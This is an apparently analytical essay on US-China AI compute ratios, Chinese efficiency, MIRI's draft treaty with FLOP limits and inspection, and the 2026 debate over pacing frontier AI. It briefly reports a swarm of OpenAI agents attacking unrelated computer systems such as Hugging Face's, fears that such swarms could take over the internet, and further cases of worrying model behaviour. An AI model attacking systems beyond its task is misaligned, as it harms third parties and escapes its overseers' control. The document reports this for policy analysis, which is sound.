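Parrack concludes that a leading American lab's 3.5-fold compute advantage speeds up its research 1.9-fold, and that the national compute ratio of 9 to 1 would give the United States about nine times as much AI labour even if the two countries' models were equally good.

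The figure of 1.9 depends on how much additional compute speeds up research. A simple way to write the relationship is:

speed ratio = (compute ratio)^α

If α were 1, doubling compute would double the speed. Getting 1.9 from 3.5 requires an α of about 0.51. Imperfect parallelisation, the reason Parrack gives, implies an α below 1 but doesn't determine its value, and the result is sensitive to that choice:

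| α | Research speed with 3.5 times the compute | Research speed with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

α may not be constant, either. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers cases in which limits on parallel work don't matter, slow progress down or prevent it from accelerating sharply. It also notes that developers could invest in making AI research easier to parallelise, and that automated researchers could improve in ability as well as number. So 1.9 is a reasonable illustration of diminishing returns rather than a measurement.

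Parrack proposes that the United States set its research compute relative to China's. An American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed and use the remaining compute for safety and security. Even if the Chinese lab spent all its compute on research, matching it would take only 29 per cent of the American lab's compute. Parrack argues that the United States could instead increase its lead by setting its research compute at twice China's. If α is 0.5, American research would then be about 1.4 times as fast as Chinese research.

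Unlike a common cap, this policy would leave China's compute unrestricted. If China used more compute for research, the United States would use more too, so the policy would protect the American position but would not set a firm limit on AI development.

Equal research speed might not preserve the current lead, however, because the Chinese lab would also gain from copying and distillation. Setting research compute at twice China's would raise research speed 1.4-fold and offset some of this gain, but perhaps not all of it.

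The way each country divides its compute could also undermine the proposal. If China put half of its single unit into one pooled research project, the two-to-one ratio would allow the United States one unit for research. But if three American labs split that unit equally and kept their work secret from one another, each would have only two-thirds as much research compute as the Chinese project. To work against a pooled effort, the ratio would have to apply to each leading lab, or the American labs would have to share research.

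The United States would also need a good estimate of Chinese research compute. ChinaTalk's low estimate of China's total compute is 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and its high estimate is 4.8 million. If the United States relied on the low estimate and the high one were correct, the amount it believed was twice China's research compute would be only three-quarters of it, assuming it was right about the share devoted to research.

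The estimate of nine times the AI labour needs fewer assumptions, because it doesn't rely on faster research. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* makes the same argument with a ratio of roughly ten to one, treating AI systems as virtual employees whose number depends on compute. The Hoover Institution's ratio would give seven times the labour. Parrack adds that this advantage would allow several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker, and considers nine something of a minimum because any compute China spent on research would leave it less to deploy.

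Nine times as many workers would not necessarily produce nine times as much. In work such as cyberattack and defence, a single success may matter more than total effort. If Chinese models used less compute for the same work, the ratio of labour would be smaller than the ratio of chips. Some American chips also run Chinese models, and Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services give these models a platform to spread. The number of chips in a country limits how much AI it can run, but doesn't show whose models do the work or which countries benefit.

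### Chinese shortages of inference compute

On 16 November 2026, users began reporting new limits on DeepSeek's free app and website. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*, some users reached a daily quota in less than two hours. DeepSeek also cut the maximum input to about 40,000 characters and stopped supporting long conversations after seven days of inactivity, or after three days for some users. In its notices, the company blamed insufficient computing power, but it published no general policy.

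东方财富网's *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, called these DeepSeek's first usage limits on free users. In May, the company had taken the narrower steps of restricting repeated requests and ending free file uploads in its expert mode. The article attributed those steps mainly to people exploiting free access with automated programs.

*调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (冀, 2026) reported that weekly use of V4.1-Flash through OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many models, had risen from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in the week before the November limits. DeepSeek had also recorded at least five partial outages or other faults since the start of October, including a five-hour failure on 15 October. Some of these affected the paid service for developers, which the limits didn't cover.

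If V4.1-Flash has about 13 billion active parameters, like V4-Flash, processing 59.2 trillion tokens would take roughly 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Less than two weeks of this traffic would use as much compute as V4-Flash's pre-training run. The true figure may be much lower, because servers can reuse stored results for text they have already processed, and other companies may have handled some of the traffic. But the estimate leaves out DeepSeek's own app and any developers who connect to DeepSeek directly. Inference can compete with training for a lab's chips.

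Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in July that the company knew how to train better models but lacked the compute. He was raising money at the time, so he had reason to emphasise a problem that money might solve, but the outages and limits on users fit his account. DeepSeek reportedly raised another 105.5 billion yuan in October, and investors expected most of it to go into computing infrastructure.

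American export policy may make the shortage worse. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) connects DeepSeek's limits with the American rule on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. The United States announced the rule on 16 November, the day the limits became public, so the rule probably did not cause them. But Chinese customers' rented chips make up over a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute available to China. If the rule cut off access to most of these chips, Chinese companies would have less compute for both training and inference.

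American companies are short of compute too. Leicht's *Cut Off* described repeated shortages at leading developers and reported that Anthropic had sought capacity in underused data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI. In May, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, opposed chip exports to China partly because every chip sold there was one fewer for American companies and their allies. A shortage means that demand exceeds supply, so it can occur even in the country with far more chips. DeepSeek also had no paid plan for ordinary users of its app, so it had little choice but to ration a free service.

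For a company in DeepSeek's position, the effect of a cap would depend heavily on whether it limited training or total chips. An industry insider told Yicai Global that DeepSeek might have to choose among training, its paid service and free chat. A cap on training could free chips for the other two. A cap on total chips that reduced DeepSeek's stock would make the choice harder, even if its models used each chip more efficiently than American models did.

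## A draft treaty with a fixed training limit

A treaty would have to turn these distinctions into numbers that inspectors could check. In November 2025, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop everyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

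### How the agreement would work

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries and would be the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body would run the inspections. The limits on training depend on total FLOP:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
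| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

A developer planning a run in the monitored range would have to submit its code and data, along with an estimate of the FLOP the run would use. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing, so either country could block it. The run could use only methods on an approved list. Operations on 8-bit numbers would count in full, so a developer couldn't fit a larger run under the limit by lowering precision. The technical body could exempt work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

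To make secret training difficult, the treaty would give countries 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They can perform 10^22 FLOP in a week but would need two years for 10^24. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

Companies could keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to tell training from inference. One method is to connect chips with slow cables, because current training methods move far more data between chips than inference does. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was being used for, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

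The agreement would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

### Why the authors would restrict research

A limit on FLOP alone leaves developers free to improve their methods. The authors assume that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the smallest cluster capable of dangerous training would shrink at the same rate, until inspectors had to monitor home computers. The authors doubt this is feasible and think it would be wrong to try.

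Progress can also come in jumps. By the estimate the authors cite, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, about two years of progress at the usual rate. If the compute needed fell steadily, the parties would at least see their limit losing its effect, but a jump might come without warning. Someone might also find a completely different approach to AI that needs little compute, which a compute limit would not stop.

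The authors admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but they accept this because they consider a race to superintelligence far more dangerous. They also argue that a halt has to include China, since the nearest Chinese company might catch up after only about six months of an American pause.

The lead would not disappear at once, because American companies could keep using their existing models. But their new models would have to stay under the same limit as Chinese ones. To train anything in the monitored range, they would also have to show their code to inspectors, and the technical body would pass what it learned to both governments. Methods that only American labs know would probably not stay secret for long, which would move r towards 1. The technical body would also normally approve sales of AI chips between members. This would remove one obstacle to China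 buying more chips for inference, though the United States could still keep its own export controls.

Chinese labs could also continue to distil existing American models. A lab could train a model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters on 34 billion tokens without telling the inspectors, because this takes about 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek used about an eighth as many tokens to distil R1 into Qwen. With approval, the lab could train an existing model on up to 340 billion tokens.

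### The limit applied to real models

Both countries already train models with well over 10^24 FLOP. The draft's estimates are about 4 × 10^24 for R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, lists 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for K2, which works out to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Even V4-Flash, DeepSeek's small and efficient model, took 2.5 × 10^24. To stay within the limit, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on at most 4.5 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion.

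The lower limit for existing models would also have affected DeepSeek. The training that turned V3 into R1 took between 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP (based on DeepSeek's chip-hours) and 6 × 10^23 FLOP (Epoch AI's estimate). Both figures exceed the limit, so DeepSeek could not have made R1 this way even if V3 had existed before the treaty.

The draft treaty sets its training limit below current practice to leave room for better methods. The paper cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

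China's efficiency therefore doesn't exempt it from a cap of 10^24 FLOP. American labs could still use their extra chips to train more models of the permitted size, but only if Chinese inspectors approved each run.

### Higher limits

Whether a higher limit would bind China depends largely on how much compute Moonshot's Kimi K3 took. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter analysis, puts K3's active parameters at 104.2 billion, and Applied Compute, which has trained K3 further, gives almost the same number. If Moonshot used as many tokens as it had for K2, K3 took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If it used the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, K3 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. V4-Pro's pre-training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the lower estimate for K3. Adding reinforcement learning in the same proportion as for R1, about 5 per cent, would bring V4-Pro's total to just over 10^25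 FLOP.

Among American models, Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The next table compares these models with four possible limits. The last column assumes that an American lab trains up to the limit, and that a Chinese lab does the same if it can and otherwise uses 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Limit on a run | American models above it | Chinese models above it | China leads if r is above |
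|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 4 | V3, R1, Kimi K2, V4-Flash, V4-Pro, Kimi K3 | 1 |
| 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 4 | Probably Kimi K3, perhaps V4-Pro | 1 |
| 10^26 | Grok 4 | None known | 5 to 10 |
| 10^27 | None known | None known | 50 to 100 |

A limit of 10^26 FLOP would stop only American developers. To reach it, Moonshot would have had to train K3 on 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. But China is very unlikely to take the lead under that limit, because its labs would have to be at least five times as efficient as America's. At 10^25 or below, a small Chinese advantage in efficiency would be enough, but the limit would restrict Chinese labs as well.

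By these figures, the largest American run used 25 to 50 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one, a much wider gap than the ninefold gap in chips. Grok 4 is probably an extreme case, since many people think xAI used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods. Other American labs may have reached similar capability with less compute.

A limit of 10^27 is harder to judge. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) invited predictions on whether anyone would train a model with that much compute before June 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs kept that pace after Grok 4's release in July 2025, one would have passed 10^27 around the end of that year. No published estimate confirms this, and the leading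 American companies keep such figures secret, so it is unclear whether the limit already binds American labs or does not yet bind anyone.

A limit of 10^26 might come to bind China too. If the compute used in Chinese training runs also grew fivefold a year from K3's level, it would reach 10^26 in the second half of 2027. Tighter American chip controls could delay that considerably.

Outsiders can't reliably tell which models exceed a limit. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores. This works if the developer is about as efficient as others. An unusually efficient lab would seem to have used more compute than it did, and might be falsely accused of breaking the treaty. Inspectors would therefore need records from the chips.

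### Estimates of yearly efficiency gains

All these comparisons use the methods of 2024 to 2026. How long they stay valid depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, which researchers have estimated at between threefold and 60-fold a year.

The threefold figure, which the draft uses, comes from work that Anson Ho led in 2024 on language models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training. In their later study of 179 models, Ho and colleagues related a model's capability to its training compute:

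capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is how much additional compute raises capability, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The researchers' average estimates were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, so the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. But k is hard to measure. Estimating it from the Llama 2 models alone gives a fourfold fall, and from Llama 3.1 alone a 20-fold fall. The full range of estimates runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

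Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, because the compute used to train the teacher doesn't appear in the student's total. In a separate review, Epoch AI tried to account for all training, including the reinforcement learning that most studies leave out. Its best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to 50-fold. Epoch AI also reports a serious objection to such studies, which is that they often assume every lab has equally good methods at any given time. Dropping that assumption might make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

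The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Scher analyzed models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher combined capability scores from Artificial Analysis, which averaged ten benchmarks, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For each of several scores, Scher selected every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. A line through those models shows how quickly the compute needed for that score fell.

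The median line falls by 1.21 powers of ten a year, or 16-fold. Scher also calculated an average that gave more weight to scores with more data, and got 1.76 powers of ten, or 57-fold, which Scher rounded to 60. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated an overall rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to 200-fold.

Many of the lines depend on very few models. For a score of 45, the fitted rate was 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3 reached that score first, using an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with a far lower estimated total. Anthropic had been more efficient all along, so the difference did not reflect a week of progress. Epoch AI calls rates like this ludicrous and says they reduce its trust in the method. Ho and colleagues had tried much the same approach, found falls from twofold to 400-fold with a median of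 about tenfold, and considered the approach unreliable.

When Scher left out the most compute-heavy models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is the safer figure. It could still be too high, because developers increasingly train for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks and newer models often score higher by reasoning at length, which uses inference compute that the analysis doesn't count. The threefold estimate, by contrast, is probably too low for recent years because it omits everything after pre-training.

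Kimi K3 is a more modest example from a single lab. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that it is 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which Moonshot released a year earlier, and attributes the gain to the model's design. Better data and reinforcement learning could have increased the gain further.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is usually faster than progress at the frontier because followers can copy and distil. Frontier progress is how far the best models would advance if their training compute stayed fixed. It is hard to observe because the leading labs keep adding compute.

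On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the best models have gained about 0.55 points a year, similar to the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They roughly estimate that better methods and data alone would add about 0.3 points a year if training compute were held constant, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. A fixed limit without a restriction on research might therefore cut the speed of progress at the frontier by somewhat less than half.

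Under a treaty, catch-up progress would determine how soon a permitted training run could match the best models that existed when the treaty began. China would gain more from this, since American companies would already have most of those models. Once permitted runs had caught up, further advances would depend on frontier progress, and neither country would have a stronger model to learn from.

### How quickly a fixed limit loosens

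If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, the time until a fixed limit allows something that once took m times as much compute is:

time in years = ln(m) ÷ ln(g)

The table applies this to the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4's compute was 500 times the limit, so the third column uses m = 500. The last column gives the limit that would be as strict after two years as 10^24 FLOP was at the start.

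| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold loosening | Time to allow what took Grok 4's compute | Equally strict limit after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 68 months | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 42 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 32 months | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 25 months | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 18 months | 2.8 × 10^20 |

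Scher compared two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months later. The newer model performed better, though it was trained with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a tenth as much as the older one. The draft's limit would have banned the older model but allowed the newer one. However, the newer model writes many more tokens to reach its answers and costs more to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

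The faster rates probably wouldn't last under a treaty. They come from years when labs kept training larger models, which gave followers better teacher models and increased any gains that depend on scale. But even if efficiency only tripled each year, a limit expected to last for decades would allow ten times as much effective compute after about two years.

### Lowering the limit

The most obvious remedy is to lower the limit as methods improve. If efficiency improved 20-fold a year, the parties would have to lower it to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP within two years. Sixteen H100s can do that much in less than two days, so inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters too. To keep an unmonitored cluster two years away from the limit, the parties would have to reduce the maximum unmonitored size from 16 H100s to about five after one year of threefold improvement. After one year of 20-fold improvement,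 even a single H100 would be too many.

Inspectors would find this increasingly hard to verify. According to the draft, a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 is probably not much harder. It is unclear how hard it would be to find one with 1,000, and those with fewer than 100 would probably be hard to find. Developers could also spread a run across many small sites. *The Closing Window*, Barnett's 2026 paper, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent state might evade such checks.

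Searching for small clusters would be especially awkward for China. It would have to declare its smuggled chips, and American inspectors would have trouble confirming that it had declared them all because, as Barnett notes, such chips may leave no trace in sales or financial records. The United States would have many more chips to declare, but most are in large data centres that are well known.

If the limit started at 10^24, each reduction would cut both countries' training compute by the same proportion. If it started at 10^26, the early reductions would cut only American labs' training compute, and Chinese labs would start to lose compute when the limit fell to about 2 × 10^25. China would therefore have a reason to support the early reductions and oppose the later ones.

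Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto, so either could refuse to lower the limit if it thought it was gaining from better methods.

### Restricting research

If research restrictions worked, the parties wouldn't have to keep lowering the limit. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can withdraw a method once others know it. A treaty that added research restrictions only after several years wouldn't undo what developers had already discovered.

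The United States would probably give up more future progress, because it has more compute for experiments that could lower r. Stopping that research would protect China from America's faster discoveries. American law might also be an obstacle, because courts have never settled whether the government can restrict research that private citizens produce on their own. The draft cites a 1979 case in which the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

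China would lose a way to get more from its limited chips, because the draft's commentary would extend the restrictions to better inference methods. DeepSeek might then be unable to develop another technique like its sparse attention. The ban on improving chips could also slow China's efforts to replace Nvidia's hardware if the parties treated catching up with existing technology as an advance.

Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so the draft proposes interviewing researchers, checking where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Monitoring so few people is conceivable, and a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

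Small projects are a greater problem because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without attracting attention. Barnett adds that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. A country with no secret programme would then struggle to prove it. If AI systems could do the research themselves, tracking people would achieve much less.

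### Monitoring inference

The draft allows existing models to run without checks on what they are doing. The reason given in August 2025 was that those models were not clearly capable enough to help much with building superintelligence. The draft says inference would need controls too if models became able to automate AI research or cause catastrophic harm. Models have improved greatly since then, so the parties to a treaty signed now would have to reconsider whether inference needs controls.

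*The Closing Window* describes two ways to monitor inference. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as AI research or the design of biological weapons, or they could verify that chips run only approved models. Both are more intrusive than checking for large training runs, because inspectors would also have to cover the small clusters that can run a finished model.

A country also couldn't prove that it had deleted a dangerous model. Developers make many copies during training, and even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and people around the world have already downloaded them. A treaty could restrict future releases from Moonshot or DeepSeek, but it couldn't retrieve the existing copies of K3 or V4-Pro.

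The United States would bear most of the burden of monitoring inference. It has far more chips than China and sells far more AI services, so inspectors would see more of its companies' business and their customers' data. If inspectors could not find a reliable way to monitor inference, the draft would require owners to switch the chips off, and the United States would lose its advantage in inference.

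## The American dispute over pacing AI in autumn 2026

MIRI's draft treaty would put both countries under the same limit and give up the American lead. The best-known American proposal of autumn 2026 instead aimed to slow AI development while keeping that lead. It took its name from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not call for an immediate slowdown, and noted that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

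### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Two developments had persuaded him. AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, which had sped up progress since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

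Pacing, as Amodei defined it, would not stop companies from training models. They would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
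2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The industry had not agreed on what the limits would apply to. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) listed several possibilities, including model capabilities, the allocation of compute, and the division of resources between running current models and developing new ones. Only a limit on compute would directly raise the question of Chinese efficiency.

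China is a factor in the plan well before the third step. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. If American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the risks that the American companies were trying to avoid. China might also become able to dominate democracies militarily.

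Amodei therefore wanted to extend the lead. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of foreign data centres, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted better security at AI companies and action against distillation. According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he expected these measures, if well executed, to widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

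A slowdown limited by the American lead would be short. Suppose the lead is seven months, the average lag that Epoch AI reports for Chinese models, and both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed. China would catch up in seven months if American labs stopped completely, or in 14 months if they went at half speed. Either way, American models would end up seven months behind where they would have been. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. For that, Chinese labs would also have to fall five to 17 months behind their own schedule, whether because of chip controls, an agreement, or the lack of stronger American models to learn from.

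Other industry leaders reacted favourably. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing development. But Leicht and Singer pointed out that not every leading developer agreed, and that one developer racing ahead could leave the risk almost as high as before.

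### What the November sequel adds

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turns the plan into an outline for American legislation. It has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (models building their own successors without human help), and pacing the frontier.

Amodei still wanted to pursue coordination with China on safety without loosening export controls. He welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. He called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

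In September, Amodei had treated America's lead over China as a limit on how far the United States could slow down. In his second essay, he also argued that the lead gave the country room to slow down. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei asked Congress to pass three bills on chips: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

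A week later, Amodei was more open to a pause. He would support one as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). But he doubted that such an agreement could last, and preferred a mix of national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, 2026).

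### What each position assumes

President Trump rejected the September proposal within days. He called the campaign a conspiracy that benefits China, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). He objected to slowing down, but not to all oversight. Later that month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, encouraged steps similar to the embedded evaluators that Amodei had proposed.

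Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, gave a fuller case for Trump's view that whoever wins AI, wins. A country can win by reaching superintelligence first, or by releasing the open models that everyone else builds on. Leavy thought Amodei's plan threatened both. China already led in open models, and people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. The downloads show that Qwen was popular, but not how much compute it needed or whether China could overtake the best closed American models.

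Amodei argues that the United States can safely slow AI development only as far as its lead over China allows, and that chip controls can lengthen that lead. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China closely, attributes a similar view to many American hawks. They reason that if recursive self-improvement is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the United States can accept one only if something also slows China.

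Parrack is more optimistic. On Parrack's figures, a leading American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research and still have most of its chips left for safety work. Mowshowitz also thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes preparing for joint limits before anyone decides to impose them. It recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write guidelines on managing rapid capability gains and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Verification is the difficult part; Leicht and Singer describe the science as nascent and say it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

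| Position | Held by | Assumption about compute or efficiency | Assumption about trust or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down gives China the lead | Trump, Leavy | China is close enough to overtake | China will not slow down too |
| Chip controls must hold China back | Amodei | China can't make up for lost chips with better methods | The United States can stop smuggling, renting and distillation |
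| The compute lead makes slowing affordable | Parrack | Chinese labs are not several times as efficient | The United States can estimate China's research compute |
| Prepare limits that both sides can verify | IFP | None needed | Each side can check the other |

Only Parrack's position rests mainly on a claim about efficiency. Trump's and Leavy's rest mostly on distrust, and efficiency matters less to them because even a less efficient China would eventually overtake a country that had stopped. Amodei's position requires both that enforcement works and that Chinese labs can't easily replace missing chips with better methods, because if they could, even strict enforcement would gain little time.

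Shultz also questions the assumption that American companies are carefully avoiding risks that China would take if it led in AI. OpenAI had just admitted six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models. If American labs are not much safer than Chinese ones, preserving the American lead does less for safety, though it might still matter militarily.

### Whether the positions are consistent

"Chinese labs are more efficient" can mean two things, with opposite implications for a cap. One is that they get more capability from each unit of compute, so that r is above 1. An equal cap could then put China ahead. If r is 2, capping both countries at China's compute stock would turn a 4.5-to-1 American lead into a 2-to-1 Chinese lead. Someone who believes this can consistently oppose an equal cap.

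The other meaning is that clever methods have made compute unimportant. In that case, the United States would lose little by giving compute up. The earlier formula for research speed shows how much depends on α, which measures how far extra compute speeds up research:

| α | American research speed with nine times China's compute | Speed lost under an equal cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 times China's | 20% |
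| 0.5 | 3 times | 67% |
| 1.0 | 9 times | 89% |

A critic who says that efficiency has made chip controls pointless is assuming something close to the top row, so they can't also claim that an equal cap would take away America's main advantage. They could still object that controls are impossible to enforce, because that objection concerns smuggling and renting.

Anthropic's statements belong near the bottom of the table. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient in frontier models. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Earlier in 2025, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's releases made export controls even more important, in a line quoted by ChinaTalk.

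Chinese executives give some support to this view. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes a Tencent vice-president who called limited computing resources the company's most severe problem. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said that American restrictions mean Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power for the same results. Taken literally, that is an r of 0.25 to 0.5. Liang had reason to emphasise the restrictions' harm, and a rough remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a training record. Still, his remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that scarcity had already given Chinese labs a general advantage in efficiency.

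If compute is this important, an equal cap would take away America's main advantage, so it makes sense that Amodei wants a slowdown that preserves the compute gap. But Anthropic then has to explain why Chinese models are so close behind. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the company says Chinese labs smuggle chips, rent American ones abroad and distil American models. Anthropic also cites an estimate that Huawei's total computing capacity will be 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

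That answer weakens Amodei's warning about China pulling ahead, because labs that depend on American models would slow down once they had caught up. The end of the lead might therefore be less dangerous than Amodei suggests, at least if American labs kept their larger stock of compute and could speed up again.

The Trump administration has licensed exports to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip that is still useful for AI. That policy is hard to reconcile with its rhetoric. If America's lead is so thin that slowing down would give it to China, selling China compute is risky too. Revenue and good relations with Beijing may justify the sales, but then Washington is already trading some of its lead for other benefits, and a verified agreement could be another such trade.

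Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, defends chip sales on different grounds. According to Rhodium Group, he and his allies think that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance, whereas sales keep it dependent on American technology. They also regard recursive self-improvement as a normal step in AI development. If they are right, a temporary lead matters less, and the United States would give up less by accepting a temporary cap. The safety argument for a cap would also be weaker, because a sudden loss of control would be less likely.

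Parrack's argument supports a limit on research, because American companies would keep their chips and could return to research if China pulled ahead. It doesn't support an equal cap on total chips, which would remove the reserve they would need to catch up.

### The November rule

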